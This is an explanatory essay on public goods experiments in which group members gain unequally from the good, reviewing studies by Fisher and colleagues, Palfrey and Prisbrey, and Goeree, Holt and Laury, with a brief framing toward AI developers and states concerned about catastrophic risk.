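# Public goods experiments in which players value the good differently, and what they suggest for AI labs and states

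## The public goods game and what it means to value the good more

A public good, such as clean air, flood barriers or national defence, benefits every member of a group, including those who did not contribute to it. Because the group cannot exclude them, each person has a reason to let others contribute instead. Economists call this free-riding, and it often leaves a group with less of the good than its members would like.

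Researchers have studied the problem since the 1970s with an experiment called the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for money. Members then decide, at the same time and usually without talking, how many tokens to keep in a private account and how many to give to a common project. A token in the private account earns money only for its owner, while a token in the project earns money for every member.

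In most public goods experiments, every player gains equally from the good. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, compared this design to an auction in which the experimenter tells all four bidders that the object is worth exactly $1.58 to each of them. They thought a researcher would learn little from either about how people's behaviour responds to value. Outside the laboratory, people seldom gain equally from a public good. Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, mention that a farmer with a large plot gains more from a regional irrigation system than a neighbour with a small one, and that governments that expect terrorist attacks have more reason than others to pay for preventing them. AI developers and governments that worry about catastrophic risk may be in a similar position relative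 to rivals who worry less, so experiments with unequal gains are relevant here.

### Earnings and dominant strategies

In the standard version of the game, a member's earnings in one round, counted in tokens, are:

earnings of member i = endowment − own contribution + a_i × total contributions

The number a_i is member i's return, which economists call the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines it as the ratio of benefit to cost when a member moves one token from the private account to the group account. The game is linear, so the tenth token in the project pays as much as the first.

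When a member gives one more token, their private account falls by 1 and the project pays them a_i, so their earnings change by a_i − 1 regardless of what the other members give. If a_i is below 1, the giver loses money on every token given, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy. If a_i is above 1, the giver makes money on every token given, so giving everything is dominant.

Each token given costs the giver 1 and pays the group the sum of all members' returns. When that sum is above 1, each token given raises the group's combined earnings, so the group earns the most when everyone gives everything. The social dilemma arises when the sum is above 1 but each member's own return is below 1. Repeating the game a known number of times does not remove the problem for players who care only about money. They have no reason to give in the last round, so they have none in the round before it,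 and so on back to the start. Real players usually begin by giving about half of their tokens and then give less as the rounds go by.

The per capita measure separates a member's own incentive from the size of the group. With a return of 0.3 for everyone, each token given produces benefits worth 1.2 tokens in a group of four and 30 tokens in a group of 100, while the giver loses 0.7 of a token in either group. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the return shrank as the group grew. When Isaac and colleagues later used the same returns in groups of different sizes, groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10.

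### Two members who gain more and two who gain less

In this example, four group members have 10 tokens each. Two have a return of 0.7 and two have a return of 0.3. The returns add up to 2, so each token given doubles in value for the group, but no member earns more by giving. The table shows what happens if some members give all their tokens and the rest give none.

| Who gives everything | Each high-return member earns | Each low-return member earns | Group total |
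|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| One high-return member | 7 (the giver), 17 (the other) | 13 | 50 |
| Both high-return members | 14 | 16 | 60 |
| Both low-return members | 24 | 6 | 60 |
| Everyone | 28 | 12 | 80 |

Every member earns more when all four give than when no one does, but a high-return member gains 18 tokens and a low-return member only 2. Among the outcomes in the table, a low-return member does best when only the high-return pair gives, earning 16 tokens against 12 when all four give. The high-return members each earn 14 tokens instead of 10 if only the two of them give, and 28 if the low-return members join in. So each type wants the other to give, but the low-return members have less to lose by waiting.

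The high-return pair also faces a two-person prisoner's dilemma inside the larger one. If both give, each earns 14, but if only one gives, that member earns 7 and the partner 17. *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a subgroup may gain even if only its own members contribute, but still has to solve a collective action problem. Its members may also be irritated that everyone else rides free.

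If the low return were lower still, an agreement that everyone contribute could leave the low-return members worse off. When all four give 10 tokens, a member receives 40 times the return, which exceeds the 10 they would have without the project only if the return is above one quarter. With a return of 0.2, that member would end up with 8, even though the group's total would still rise to 72. Robbett (2016), in *Sustaining cooperation in heterogeneous groups*, notes that unequal returns leave the equilibrium and the social optimum unchanged as long as every return lies between 1/n and 1, where n is the number of members. Within those limits, unequal returns change only how tempting it is to free-ride. Free-riding stops being dominant once a member's return reaches 1, and a member stops gaining from full cooperation once their return falls to 1/n.

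Each token contributed in this game adds one token's worth to the group's net earnings, whether it comes from a high-return or a low-return member, so efficiency does not determine who should give. To show that those who value the good more ought to contribute more, one needs either an argument from fairness or a different game. Robbett designed a game in which group earnings are highest when high demanders give everything and low demanders give half.

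### When one member would pay alone

A member with a return above 1 makes a group what the economist Mancur Olson called "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a privileged group, at least one member has an incentive to see the good provided even when that member must bear the whole cost. In an "intermediate" group, no single member gains enough to pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who helps. Such a group may or may not obtain the good, and Olson thought it needs some coordination to do so.

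Olson's condition applies directly to the linear game. He expected the good to be provided if a member's share of the group's total gain was larger than the ratio of the cost to that gain. For one token, the share is a_i divided by the sum of the returns, and the ratio is 1 divided by the same sum, so the share is larger exactly when a_i is above 1. In the four-member group, a high-return member's share is 0.7/2, or 0.35, which is below the ratio of 0.5, so the group is intermediate. Reuben and Riedl's experiment on privileged groups used groups of three with returns of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The high-return member's share there is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.4, so the condition is met.

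Privileged groups can still end up with too little of the good, because once the member who gains most has bought as much as they want, nobody else has a reason to add to it. Olson concluded that small groups show a systematic tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small, by which he meant only that the largest beneficiary pays more than a proportionate share of the cost.

Olson also doubted that the largest beneficiary could bargain its way out. Such a member can threaten to provide less unless the others provide more, but Olson thought the threat lacked credibility because carrying it out would hurt that member more than the others. The linear game partly supports this argument. With returns of 1.5 and 0.5, a high-return member who withholds a token loses 0.5, and so does each low-return member, so the threat hurts the member who carries it out, but no more than it hurts each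 low-return member. A member with a return of 0.7 gains 0.3 by withholding a token. The others can easily believe that such a member will stop giving, though they may suspect that it would happen whatever they did. Valuing the good more is therefore a bargaining weakness mainly for members whose return is above 1.

### Four kinds of inequality

Members of a group can differ in how much they value the public good, how much giving costs them, how much their tokens produce and how many tokens they have. Experimenters have varied all four, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

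Unequal value and unequal cost are the hardest to tell apart because they can produce the same MPCR. The MPCR is a ratio, so an experimenter can lower it by making the project pay a member less or by making a kept token pay that member more. Palfrey and Prisbrey varied the value of a kept token, drawing it at random between 1 and 20 for each member and each decision, while a token given was worth the same to all four members of a group.

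The table below shows two ways to create returns of 0.7 and 0.3 in a group with two members of each type. All amounts are in cents per token.

| What differs between members | Return | Value of a kept token | Giver's own gain from a token given | Gain to the other three together | Net gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the good | 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 39 | 30 |
| Value of the good | 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 51 | 30 |
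| Cost of giving | 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 63 | 54 |
| Cost of giving | 0.3 | 70 | 21 | 63 | 14 |

In both versions, a high-return member can keep a token for a sure 30 cents or give it and get 21 cents back. Giving it earns the other members a total of 39 cents when members value the good differently, and 63 cents when they differ in the cost of giving. In the first version, a low-return member's token does more for the others than a high-return member's, because two of the three people it helps are high-return members. In the second, all tokens help others equally, but the group gains far more when the members with a low cost of giving are the ones who give. The group can even lose when a member with a high cost gives. In one of Palfrey and Prisbrey's conditions, a token given was worth 3 to each member, and so 12 to the group, but on average 40 percent of tokens were worth more than 12 to their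 holders if kept.

*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) distinguishes the internal return, which is what the giver gets back from a token, from the external return, which is what each other member gets from it. Many experiments raise the return for everybody, which makes giving both cheaper and more helpful, so the experimenter cannot tell which change affected people's choices. In one of the paper's treatments, a token was worth 5 cents if kept, and if given it returned 4 cents to the giver and paid each other person 2. The net cost of giving was therefore 1 cent, and the benefit to others could be varied without changing that cost.

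A more capable member produces more of the good with each token. Suppose all four members of a group receive 0.4 from each unit of the good, and one member's tokens count double. An ordinary member's token returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.2 to the others in total, while the capable member's token returns 0.8 and 2.4. The capable member therefore also has a higher MPCR, without valuing the good any more than the others do. Robbett points out that this difference matters for cooperation, because cooperating widens the gap in earnings when one member receives a high return from the good, but benefits all members equally when one is merely more productive.

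Unequal endowments don't by themselves change the returns. A member with 20 tokens and a member with 5 can both get back 0.5 from each token given, in which case they have the same reason to keep each token. But they differ in how much they can give, so an equal contribution could mean an equal number of tokens or an equal share of what each has. According to Reuben and Riedl's summary of this literature, early experiments found that unequal endowments reduced cooperation, but later ones found a decrease, an increase or no effect. These results can't substitute for evidence on unequal returns.

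### What different motives imply for high-return members

A player who cares only about money gives nothing when the return is below 1 and everything when it is above 1. Self-interest therefore gives the members of the four-member group with a return of 0.7 no reason to give more than those with a return of 0.3. If they do give more, something else must explain it. Mistakes might, since Goeree and colleagues expect errors to matter more when giving costs little.

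In the simplest model of altruism, which Goeree and colleagues use, a player cares about his or her own earnings plus the others' total earnings multiplied by a fixed weight. With the amounts in the table above, and members who value the good differently, a high-return member gives if the weight exceeds 0.23 and a low-return member if it exceeds 0.41. When the cost of giving differs instead, the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.78. Altruism thus predicts that high-return members give more in both versions, but that the gap between the types is much wider when costs differ.

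Warm glow is pleasure in the act of giving, whatever it does for others. A high-return member gives if that pleasure is worth more than 9 cents a token. This threshold is the same in both versions because warm glow doesn't depend on the benefit to others. Palfrey and Prisbrey derive a cutoff rule from this motive: a player gives everything when the value of a kept token, relative to the value of the good, is below a personal limit, and nothing when it is above. That relative value is lower for high-return members, so warm glow makes them more likely to give, as altruism does. An experimenter who wants to tell the two motives apart has to vary the external return on its own.

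Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal earnings, so its prediction depends on how a token changes the gaps between members. When member i gives a token, i's earnings change by a_i − 1 and member j's rise by a_j, so i's lead over j changes by a_i − a_j − 1. Reuben and Riedl worked through returns of 1.5 and 0.5. With these returns, a token from the high-return member leaves the gap with low-return members unchanged, so the high-return member can earn more by giving everything without creating inequality. A token from a low-return member widens the gap by 2 in the high-return member's favour, which is a reason for the low-return member to give nothing.

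The result does not carry over to returns of 0.7 and 0.3. Every token a high-return member gives lowers that member's earnings by 0.6 relative to each low-return member's. If the high-return members give everything and the others nothing, the high-return members earn 14 each and the others 16, and a member who strongly dislikes being behind may stop giving. Everyone earns about 15.6 if the high-return members give all 10 tokens and the low-return members give about 1.1 each. If everyone gives 10, the high-return members earn 28 each and the low-return members 12. Robbett identifies this conflict between equal contributions and equal earnings, which does not arise when returns and endowments are equal, as the main difficulty that unequal benefits create.

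Reciprocity, or answering kindness with kindness, makes a high-return member's giving depend on what the others give or what that member expects them to give. The others' response also depends on how they interpret the high-return member's contribution. Reuben and Riedl observe that a large contribution from someone with a return above 1 may look like plain self-interest, in which case the low-return members have nothing to repay. They add that the prediction depends on how a model defines a kind act. If kindness depends on relative income, for instance, the high-return member would not resent a low-return member who gives little. A member with a return of 0.7 loses money on every token given, so the gift looks less self-interested. But that member loses 0.3 per token where a low-return member would lose 0.7, and the low-return members may well judge the gift by that comparison.

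## Two high-return and two low-return members in one group: Fisher and colleagues, 1995

By the late 1980s, experimenters knew that people in small groups give more when the return is higher, even if it stays below 1. In the groups they had compared, every member had the same return. Fisher, Isaac and colleagues (1995), in *Heterogenous demand for public goods*, asked what happens when two members of a group have a high return and two have a low one. A high-return member might give as much as someone whose partners all have high returns, or might see how little the group gives and cut back.

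### Unequal interests before 1995

A few researchers had already put people with unequal interests into one group, but their designs make the results hard to compare. *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reviews experiments in which high school students, who believed they were in groups of 80, decided once, by telephone, how to divide their tokens. In some conditions, part of the group received 2.25 percent of whatever the project paid and the rest received 0.92 percent. The project paid about 2.2 cents per token on average, so giving up a token worth 1 cent returned roughly 0.05 or 0.02 cents to the giver. The difference had little consistent effect on giving, which is unsurprising when givers lost about 95 or 98 percent of each token's value.

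Marwell and Ames also ran groups of four with a different payment schedule, in which the project paid very little until the group had given 44 percent of its tokens. Some members could profit even if they paid for the good alone. These members gave 87 percent of their tokens, and the others gave about 60 percent. A threshold gives everyone a reason to contribute that the linear game lacks, because the tokens that carry the group past it can earn their giver more than they cost. The result therefore doesn't show that the members with the most to gain encouraged the rest.

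In *Public Goods Provision in an Experimental Environment*, Isaac, McCue and Plott (1982) used groups that mixed high and low demanders, typically five of each. High demanders valued the good more at every quantity, and nobody knew the others' values. The experimenters measured giving against the Lindahl optimum, in which each member pays in proportion to what the last unit of the good is worth to that member. Contributions began at about 38 percent of this optimum and fell to very low levels in later periods. High demanders gave more money than low demanders, but not a larger share of what the Lindahl optimum assigned them. The experiment had no uniform groups for comparison, so it could not show whether mixing the two types changed what either gave.

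Fisher and Schatzberg made that comparison in an unpublished 1988 study of two-person prisoner's dilemmas. In some pairs both players had high rewards for cooperating, in some both had low rewards, and in the rest one had high rewards and the other low. Players with low rewards cooperated equally often whoever their partner was. Players with high rewards cooperated more often than those with low rewards, but less often with a low-reward partner than with a high-reward one. This result raised the possibility that a less interested partner discourages a more interested one. The 1995 experiment tested whether this also happens in a group of four.

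### A difference in the cost of giving

Fisher and colleagues formed ten groups of four from people who had already taken part in a public goods experiment, though no group had played together before. Each group played ten periods, learned its earnings and then played ten more. A token given to the project paid every member 0.6 cents. A kept token was worth 0.8 cents to two members and 2.0 cents to the other two, so the first pair had a return of 0.75 and the second pair 0.30. The experimenters swapped these values before the second ten periods, so everyone played ten periods with each return.

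Each contributed token paid all four members the same amount, so they valued the good equally, despite the paper's title. They differed in what they gave up by contributing. The table shows earnings in cents for one period, assuming for illustration that each member has 10 tokens.

| Who gives everything | Each high-return member earns | Each low-return member earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
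| Nobody | 8 | 20 | 56 |
| Both high-return members | 12 | 32 | 88 |
| Both low-return members | 20 | 12 | 64 |
| Everyone | 24 | 24 | 96 |

The high-return members start out poorer, because their tokens are worth less if kept. If all four members give all their tokens, they contribute equally and earn equally. This removes the conflict over fairness that arises when members gain unequally from the good itself. The group also depends heavily on its high-return pair, since it gets 32 of the 40 cents that full cooperation would add if only those two give.

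Varying the cost of contributing makes mixed groups easier to compare with uniform ones. A high-return member here loses 0.2 cents for every 1.8 cents that the other three gain, a ratio of one to nine. Someone with a return of 0.75 in a uniform group faces the same ratio, and the low-return members' ratio also matches that of their counterparts in uniform groups. A player who weighs others' earnings at a fixed rate should therefore behave the same way in both settings. If the good had been worth more to some members than to others, mixing the types would also have changed how much each token helped other people.

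The drawback, according to the altruism model, is that a difference in cost may separate the types more than a difference in value would. Here an altruist with the high return starts to give when their weight on others' earnings reaches 0.11, and one with the low return when it reaches 0.78. If the same returns had come from differences in value, these thresholds would have been about 0.19 and 0.39.

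Each subject was told privately, on paper, what a kept token was worth to them. The experimenters said that this value might differ between people, but not that it did. In the version of the game that Isaac and colleagues describe, players saw the group's total after each round. A high-return member who saw a small total could not tell whether it came from people who would lose a lot by giving or from people who would lose little but kept their tokens anyway.

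### Poisoning the well, seeding, or neither

Fisher and colleagues took their baseline from uniform groups in earlier sessions by Isaac and Walker rather than running their own. They used all the experienced groups of four whose members could not communicate. In the final period, groups with a return of 0.30 gave an average of 3.65 percent of their tokens and groups with a return of 0.75 gave 26.35 percent, when the optimum was for everyone to give everything.

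Isaac and colleagues replicated the difference between those two figures fairly closely in 17 new groups of four with the lower return and ten with the higher one, even though they paid in course credit and let each round last several days. The difference seems limited to small groups, since raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 had no effect in groups of 40 and 100.

Fisher and colleagues considered three ways in which a mixed group might behave:

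- Low-return members drag the others down, which the paper calls "poisoning the well". The group as a whole then gives about as little as a uniform low-return group.
- High-return members lift the others, or "seed" their contributions, and the group gives about as much as a uniform high-return group.
- Members respond only to their own return. The group then falls halfway between the two baselines, at about 15 percent in the final period.

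A mixed group's total could fall halfway between those of the uniform groups even if people responded to one another's returns, because high-return members might give less than usual and low-return members correspondingly more. Fisher and colleagues therefore also compared each type with the same type in the uniform groups.

### What each type gave

The mixed groups' average was between the two baselines in nine of the ten periods of each sequence. It did not differ significantly in any period from the average of all the baseline groups together.

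The experiment's firmest result is that high-return members gave more than low-return members in all 20 periods. The difference was significant in only one period of the first sequence, but in all ten of the second. Members swapped returns between the sequences, so those who gave more in the second had given less in the first, and the gap can't be due to more generous people happening to receive the high return. The comparison also doesn't rely on the borrowed baseline, since both types played in the same groups.

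It is less clear why the gap was so much sharper in the second sequence. Players whose kept tokens had just fallen in value from 2.0 cents to 0.8 may have seen giving as a bargain, while those whose kept tokens had risen from 0.8 cents to 2.0 may have seen it as expensive. No group kept the same returns throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this change from that of longer practice.

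The comparison with uniform groups gave weaker results. In the table below, "strong free riders" are people who gave less than a third of their tokens on average while they had a given return.

| | High-return members | Low-return members |
|---|---|---|
| Giving compared with uniform groups | Lower in 16 of 20 periods | Higher in 15 of 20 periods |
| Periods with a significant difference | 0 | 3 |
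| Strong free riders in uniform groups | 25% | 91.6% |
| Strong free riders in mixed groups | 37.5% | 87.5% |

The two types moved towards each other, as they would if some poisoning and some seeding occurred together. But neither change in the share of strong free riders was significant. In the three periods with a significant difference for low-return members, the baseline groups showed almost no variation, so even a small difference could reach significance. Fisher and colleagues concluded that a person's own return mattered a great deal, and they became more sceptical of claims that other people's returns matter too.

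### Ten groups and a borrowed baseline

That scepticism about poisoning is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. When comparing averages for each type, Fisher and colleagues counted a difference as significant if the two 90 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. If both averages are equally uncertain, this is about as demanding as an ordinary test at the 2 percent level. Two other tests in the paper's notes, which combine the ten periods of a sequence, more often showed that high-return members gave significantly less in mixed groups than in uniform ones.

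The combined tests have the opposite weakness. They treat each period as a separate observation, although the same 20 people made the high-return decisions in all ten periods of a sequence. If the periods were independent, a shortfall in 16 or more of the 20 periods would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because one group that stops cooperating early can pull the average down for the rest of the sequence. It would be sounder to treat each group as one observation, which leaves only ten observations.

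The baseline may be even smaller. Charts in Isaac and colleagues' paper show only three of the earlier cash-paid groups of four with a return of 0.75, or 12 people. If Fisher and colleagues used these groups, the 25 percent of strong free riders in the baseline amounts to three people, compared with 15 of 40 in the mixed groups. By a standard test of two proportions, the increase would have been significant at the 10 percent level only if at least 21 of the 40 had been strong free riders, which is more than double the baseline share.

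The experimenters also did not assign people at random to mixed or uniform groups, so differences between the two sets of subjects could have hidden an effect or created one. The two sets had different information as well. Isaac and Walker had not told their subjects that everyone's return was the same, though the subjects seem to have assumed it. This difference probably matters little, because announcing it in later sessions had no significant effect overall.

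Some other evidence leans towards poisoning. Fisher and colleagues themselves cite the work of Palfrey and Prisbrey, whose subjects gave much less than usual when returns varied at random. The 1995 experiment was small, so its result is best read as a failure to detect poisoning rather than as proof that it doesn't happen.

The experiment itself also showed one clear sign of this poisoning. After five of the ten groups had played, Fisher and colleagues noticed that high-return members were giving less than the baseline in the first sequence, much as in the earlier prisoner's dilemmas. The pattern did not appear among low-return members or in the second sequence. They suspected that players had forgotten learning in training that returns might differ, and remembered only when the instructions for the second sequence mentioned it. So they reminded the remaining five groups before both sequences,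 and the poisoning in the first sequence largely disappeared.

The reminder may have made the difference, but chance could easily have done so too. The comparison is between two sets of five groups, with ten high-return members in each set at any one time, and the experimenters looked for an explanation only after seeing the data. Fisher and colleagues called the episode a mystery and pointed out that a mistaken belief in equal returns could have either raised or lowered giving.

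One possible explanation is that the reminder changed how high-return members interpreted a small total. A person who assumes that everyone gets as much back from giving as they do will see a small total as free-riding, and may stop giving. Someone who knows that others may get less back can attribute the small total to that instead. If that is right, telling high-return members about the inequality would help keep them giving. The experiment could not test this, because it recorded only what people gave. As Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) point out, such contributions depend on what people believe the others will give, so a high-return member who gives little may have become less willing to cooperate or may just expect less from the group.

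## Separating own gain, concern for others and error

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, members with high returns gave more because giving cost them less, but that does not explain why they gave at a loss. Altruism, warm glow and careless mistakes could each explain this. Two teams of economists tried to separate these explanations and reached opposite conclusions about altruism.

### A new cost for every decision

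Palfrey and Prisbrey, in their 1993 working paper, describe games at the California Institute of Technology in which the amount a player gave up by contributing changed from one decision to the next. Players made ten decisions in a row with the same three partners and then moved to a new group, four times in all. For each decision, the value of a kept token, r, was a new random number between 1 and 20 points. The value of the public good, V, was 3, 6, 10 or 15 points per token for everyone and stayed fixed for 20 decisions. A player's return was V/r, so when V was 6 the same person might have a return of 2 in one round and 0.3 in the next.

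Under Palfrey and Prisbrey's cutoff rule, a self-interested player gives a token whenever r/V is below 1. If the pleasure of giving a token is worth c times V, the cutoff rises to 1 + c. If V is 6 points and c is 0.5, the player gives tokens worth less than 9 points and keeps those worth more.

Because r kept changing, the experimenters saw each person choose at many different costs. They could therefore estimate each person's response function, which is how often that person gives at each level of r/V. In an ordinary experiment, each player's return stays the same throughout, so the experimenter sees only one point on this function.

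The working paper's best single cutoff for all players is an r/V of 1.1, which misclassifies 12.5 percent of choices. Players with this cutoff give a token as long as they get back at least 91 percent of what it is worth if kept. In a smooth curve fitted to the same data, players are equally likely to give or keep at a much higher r/V, 1.64 in their first sequence with a given set of values and 1.40 in their second. The curve probably overstates giving near the cutoff, because players gave only 37 percent of their tokens at an r/V of 1.33.

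Palfrey and Prisbrey also estimated a separate cutoff for each player in each sequence, and 56 percent of these matched pure self-interest. That share may be too high, because a player's ten decisions often fit several cutoffs equally well, and the experimenters then chose the one closest to pure self-interest. In a game where V was 6, for example, they classed one player as self-interested whose choices fitted any cutoff between 5 and 11 points.

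Even so, these players gave much less than people in groups with equal returns. With a return of 0.75 they gave 37 percent of their tokens, compared with 50 percent in Isaac and Walker's experiments, and with a return of 0.30 they gave 5 percent, compared with 20 percent. To check whether their procedures had caused the difference, Palfrey and Prisbrey ran a session in which everyone had a return of 0.30 and knew it. Giving started high and fell, much as it had in Isaac and Walker's experiments. In two more sessions they revealed everyone's token values, to test whether players had held back because nobody could recognise a generous act. Giving did not rise, and Palfrey and Prisbrey had no other explanation for the difference.

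### Mistakes that look like generosity

When r is below V, a player loses money by keeping a token. Players in the working paper kept the token in 4 percent of these decisions, and practice hardly changed the rate. When V was 3 and r was above 12, giving a token cost the player more than the whole group gained. Inexperienced players still gave the token in 4 to 8 percent of these cases, but experienced players did so only once in 129 decisions.

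The error rate of about 4 percent is an average over all token values below V, including many for which the right choice was obvious. Mistakes may be much more common when r is close to V and a wrong choice loses little money. If they were equally common however much money was at stake, they could not explain why people gave 37 percent of their tokens at a return of 0.75.

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, repeated the design with 48 economics students in Barcelona and found more error and less generosity. The best common cutoff was 1, as self-interest predicts. About 30 percent of individual cutoffs were at that level, and the rest were split almost evenly between students who tended to give at a loss and students who tended to withhold when giving paid. Choices departed from the self-interested rule for about 24 percent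 of tokens at first, and both experience and staying in the same group reduced this rate by about 3 percentage points.

Palfrey and Prisbrey argued from these results that the usual experiment makes people look more generous than they are. If every return is below 1, a confused player can only err by giving too much, so all mistakes count as contributions. When they discarded the decisions in which giving paid, the rest of the Barcelona data showed about as much giving as other experiments had. Mistakes could also explain decay, because contributions would fall as players made fewer of them.

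James Andreoni had separated kindness from confusion in another way, by paying players according to the rank of their earnings. Helping the whole group then brought no reward, so he attributed any remaining giving to confusion. He concluded in 1995 that social motives and confusion mattered about equally. However, his method gives only upper and lower limits for confusion, and *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* calls these limits rather loose in the final rounds.

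### Testing for altruism with changing values

The cutoff rule alone is not enough to distinguish warm glow from altruism. Someone who puts a weight α on the earnings of three other people gives when r/V is below 1 + 3α, so a cutoff of 1.1 could come from warm glow or from a weight of about 0.03. But because both r and V vary, researchers can compare decisions that cost the giver the same amount but help others by different amounts.

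| V | r | Cost to the giver | Gain to the other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 14 | 4 | 30 |
| 15 | 19 | 4 | 45 |

A player whose pleasure in giving is worth a fixed number of points behaves the same way in all four rows. An altruist who gives others' gain a weight of 0.1 gives only in the last row, where that gain counts for 4.5 points and the altruist loses 4 by giving.

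One result in the working paper is weak evidence against altruism as the reason players gave. At a given r/V, players were slightly less likely to give when V was higher. This would not happen if they put a fixed weight on others' earnings. It could happen if they got a pleasure from giving worth a fixed number of points, since that pleasure would matter less as the amounts grew. Larger amounts may also have made players more careful, which would have a similar effect.

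The published version, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997), also reports significant warm glow that varies from person to person and is low on average, and it statistically rejects an effect of altruism. All the cutoffs and error rates given above come from the earlier papers and are not the article's estimates of warm glow.

### Changing the benefit to others directly

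In an unpublished 1992 experiment with groups of four, Carter and colleagues had already combined a high or low return to the giver with a high or low return to each other member. According to Goeree and colleagues, both returns raised giving, and the giver's own return had the larger effect. But Carter and colleagues ran only one session of 20 people for each combination and regrouped them between rounds. The players influenced one another, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference in giving between combinations was due to chance.

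Goeree and colleagues avoided this problem by giving players no feedback, so they couldn't respond to earlier contributions or give in the hope of influencing later ones. Each of the 32 undergraduates received a handout describing ten situations and decided how many of 25 tokens to keep or contribute in each. A kept token was always worth 5 cents. A contributed token paid the giver 2 or 4 cents and every other group member between 2 and 12 cents, in groups of two or four. After everyone had finished, a die roll determined which decision counted for money.

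Four of the ten situations, all in groups of four, show the two effects side by side. Each figure is the average number of tokens given, out of 25.

| | Each other member gets 2 cents | Each other member gets 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Giver gets back 2 cents | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Giver gets back 4 cents | 10.7 | 14.3 |

Raising the giver's own return from 2 to 4 cents reduced the cost of giving from 3 cents to 1, and average giving rose from 4.9 tokens to 10.7. Raising each other member's return from 2 to 6 cents then increased the average to 14.3. In the individual choices printed in the paper, 25 of the 32 players gave more after the first change and 21 after the second.

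In the table, a saving of 2 cents for the giver had about the same effect as an extra 12 cents in total for the other three members. On that comparison, players valued a cent for someone else about a sixth as much as a cent for themselves.

Other comparisons in the same experiment were less consistent. When the giver got back 4 cents, raising each other member's return from 2 to 4 cents increased giving in pairs from 6.7 to 12.4 tokens but made no difference in groups of four (10.7 and 10.6 tokens). In an ordinary experiment that raised everyone's return from 0.4 to 0.8 (2 to 4 cents), giving in groups of four would have risen from 4.9 to 10.6 tokens. Raising only the giver's own return produced that entire increase.

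Players also cared how the benefit was divided. When each token returned 2 cents to the giver, players gave 7.7 tokens on average if it also paid 6 cents to a single partner, but only 4.9 if it paid 2 cents to each of three others. A simple altruist would give the same amount in both cases, because each token pays others 6 cents in total.

### Altruism with noisy choice

Goeree and colleagues explained the results by adding mistakes to the fixed-weight model of altruism. If α is the weight on others' earnings, the net value of giving one token, in cents, is:

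net value of giving = own return − 5 + α × total gain to the others

In the model, players choose each possible contribution with some probability, which is higher for contributions that are worth more to them. The chance of giving x tokens is proportional to exp(x × net value / μ), where μ measures how noisy the choices are. Players almost always make their best choice when μ is close to zero and choose almost at random when it is very large.

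Goeree and colleagues estimated α at 0.10, which means a typical player would give up 10 cents to provide another person with a dollar, and μ at 19. When the giver and each of the other three members get 2 cents from a token, giving it has a net value of −2.4 cents, and a player is about 24 times as likely to keep everything as to give everything. If the giver's return rises to 4 cents, the net value is −0.4 cents and keeping everything is only 1.7 times as likely as giving everything. The model predicts average contributions of 6.4 and 11.3 tokens in the two cases. Players actually contributed 4.9 and 10.7.

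Noise alone makes people give more when giving costs less, even if they have no concern for others. But noise does not make them respond to what others receive, so Goeree and colleagues needed altruism to explain the rest of the table. A model with warm glow in place of altruism fitted the data worse. When the model included both, the warm-glow estimate was not significantly different from zero.

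The average weight was 0.10, but people differed widely. Three players gave nothing in any of the ten situations. The other 29 had weights from −0.5 to 0.45, and six of these were negative, though only one significantly so. The model fit the averages better when it assumed that extra money for others matters less as the amounts grow. This version also correctly predicted the results of a 12-person follow-up with groups of up to 12 members, where the simpler model predicted too much giving.

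### Why the two teams disagree about altruism

The two teams disagree mainly about whether people give more when their gift does more good, and less about how generous people are. If one treats the working paper's cutoffs of 1.1, 1.40 and 1.64 as signs of altruism, they correspond to weights of about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.21, and the estimate by Goeree and colleagues lies within this range.

The way players encountered the benefit to others may explain part of this. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's games, V stayed the same for 20 decisions and changed only once, while r, the value of a kept token, changed every time. Players therefore had a reason to keep looking at r but could easily stop thinking about V. Goeree and colleagues gave players a handout that showed situations with different amounts next to each other and stated what each other person would get in each one. This made the benefit to others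 hard to overlook, but it may also have suggested to players that they were supposed to respond to it.

Experience with other players is another possible reason. Goeree and colleagues left out feedback partly because people in repeated games become frustrated when they see others free-ride, and frustration could weaken altruism. But feedback doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the repeated games of Isaac and his co-authors, players learned what their groups had given. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) fitted a similar model to those games in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* and found altruism and noise but no warm glow, the reverse of Palfrey and Prisbrey's result.

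That evidence rests partly on people giving more in larger groups when returns were low, but they might have done so for reasons other than altruism. Players in repeated games can also give to encourage others to give, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such strategies. The experiment by Goeree and colleagues provides the strongest evidence for altruism because its players could not encourage others by giving, but it had only 32 players.

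### What players do when they have given more than others

Giving in a repeated game can also depend on what other members did in the previous round. In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel estimated how much each person changed their contribution after giving more or less than the others' average, controlling for the person's own earlier contributions. They reanalysed two older datasets, one from Isaac and Walker's 84 players and the other from 80 players in Andreoni's experiment on positive and negative wording.

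Players who had given more than average cut their giving by about 60 percent of the excess, while those who had given less than average did not increase theirs. The pattern was much the same in both sets of data, although Andreoni's players changed partners every round and so had no particular group to discipline. Ashley and colleagues concluded that people dislike earning less than others but hardly mind earning more, a lopsided form of inequity aversion.

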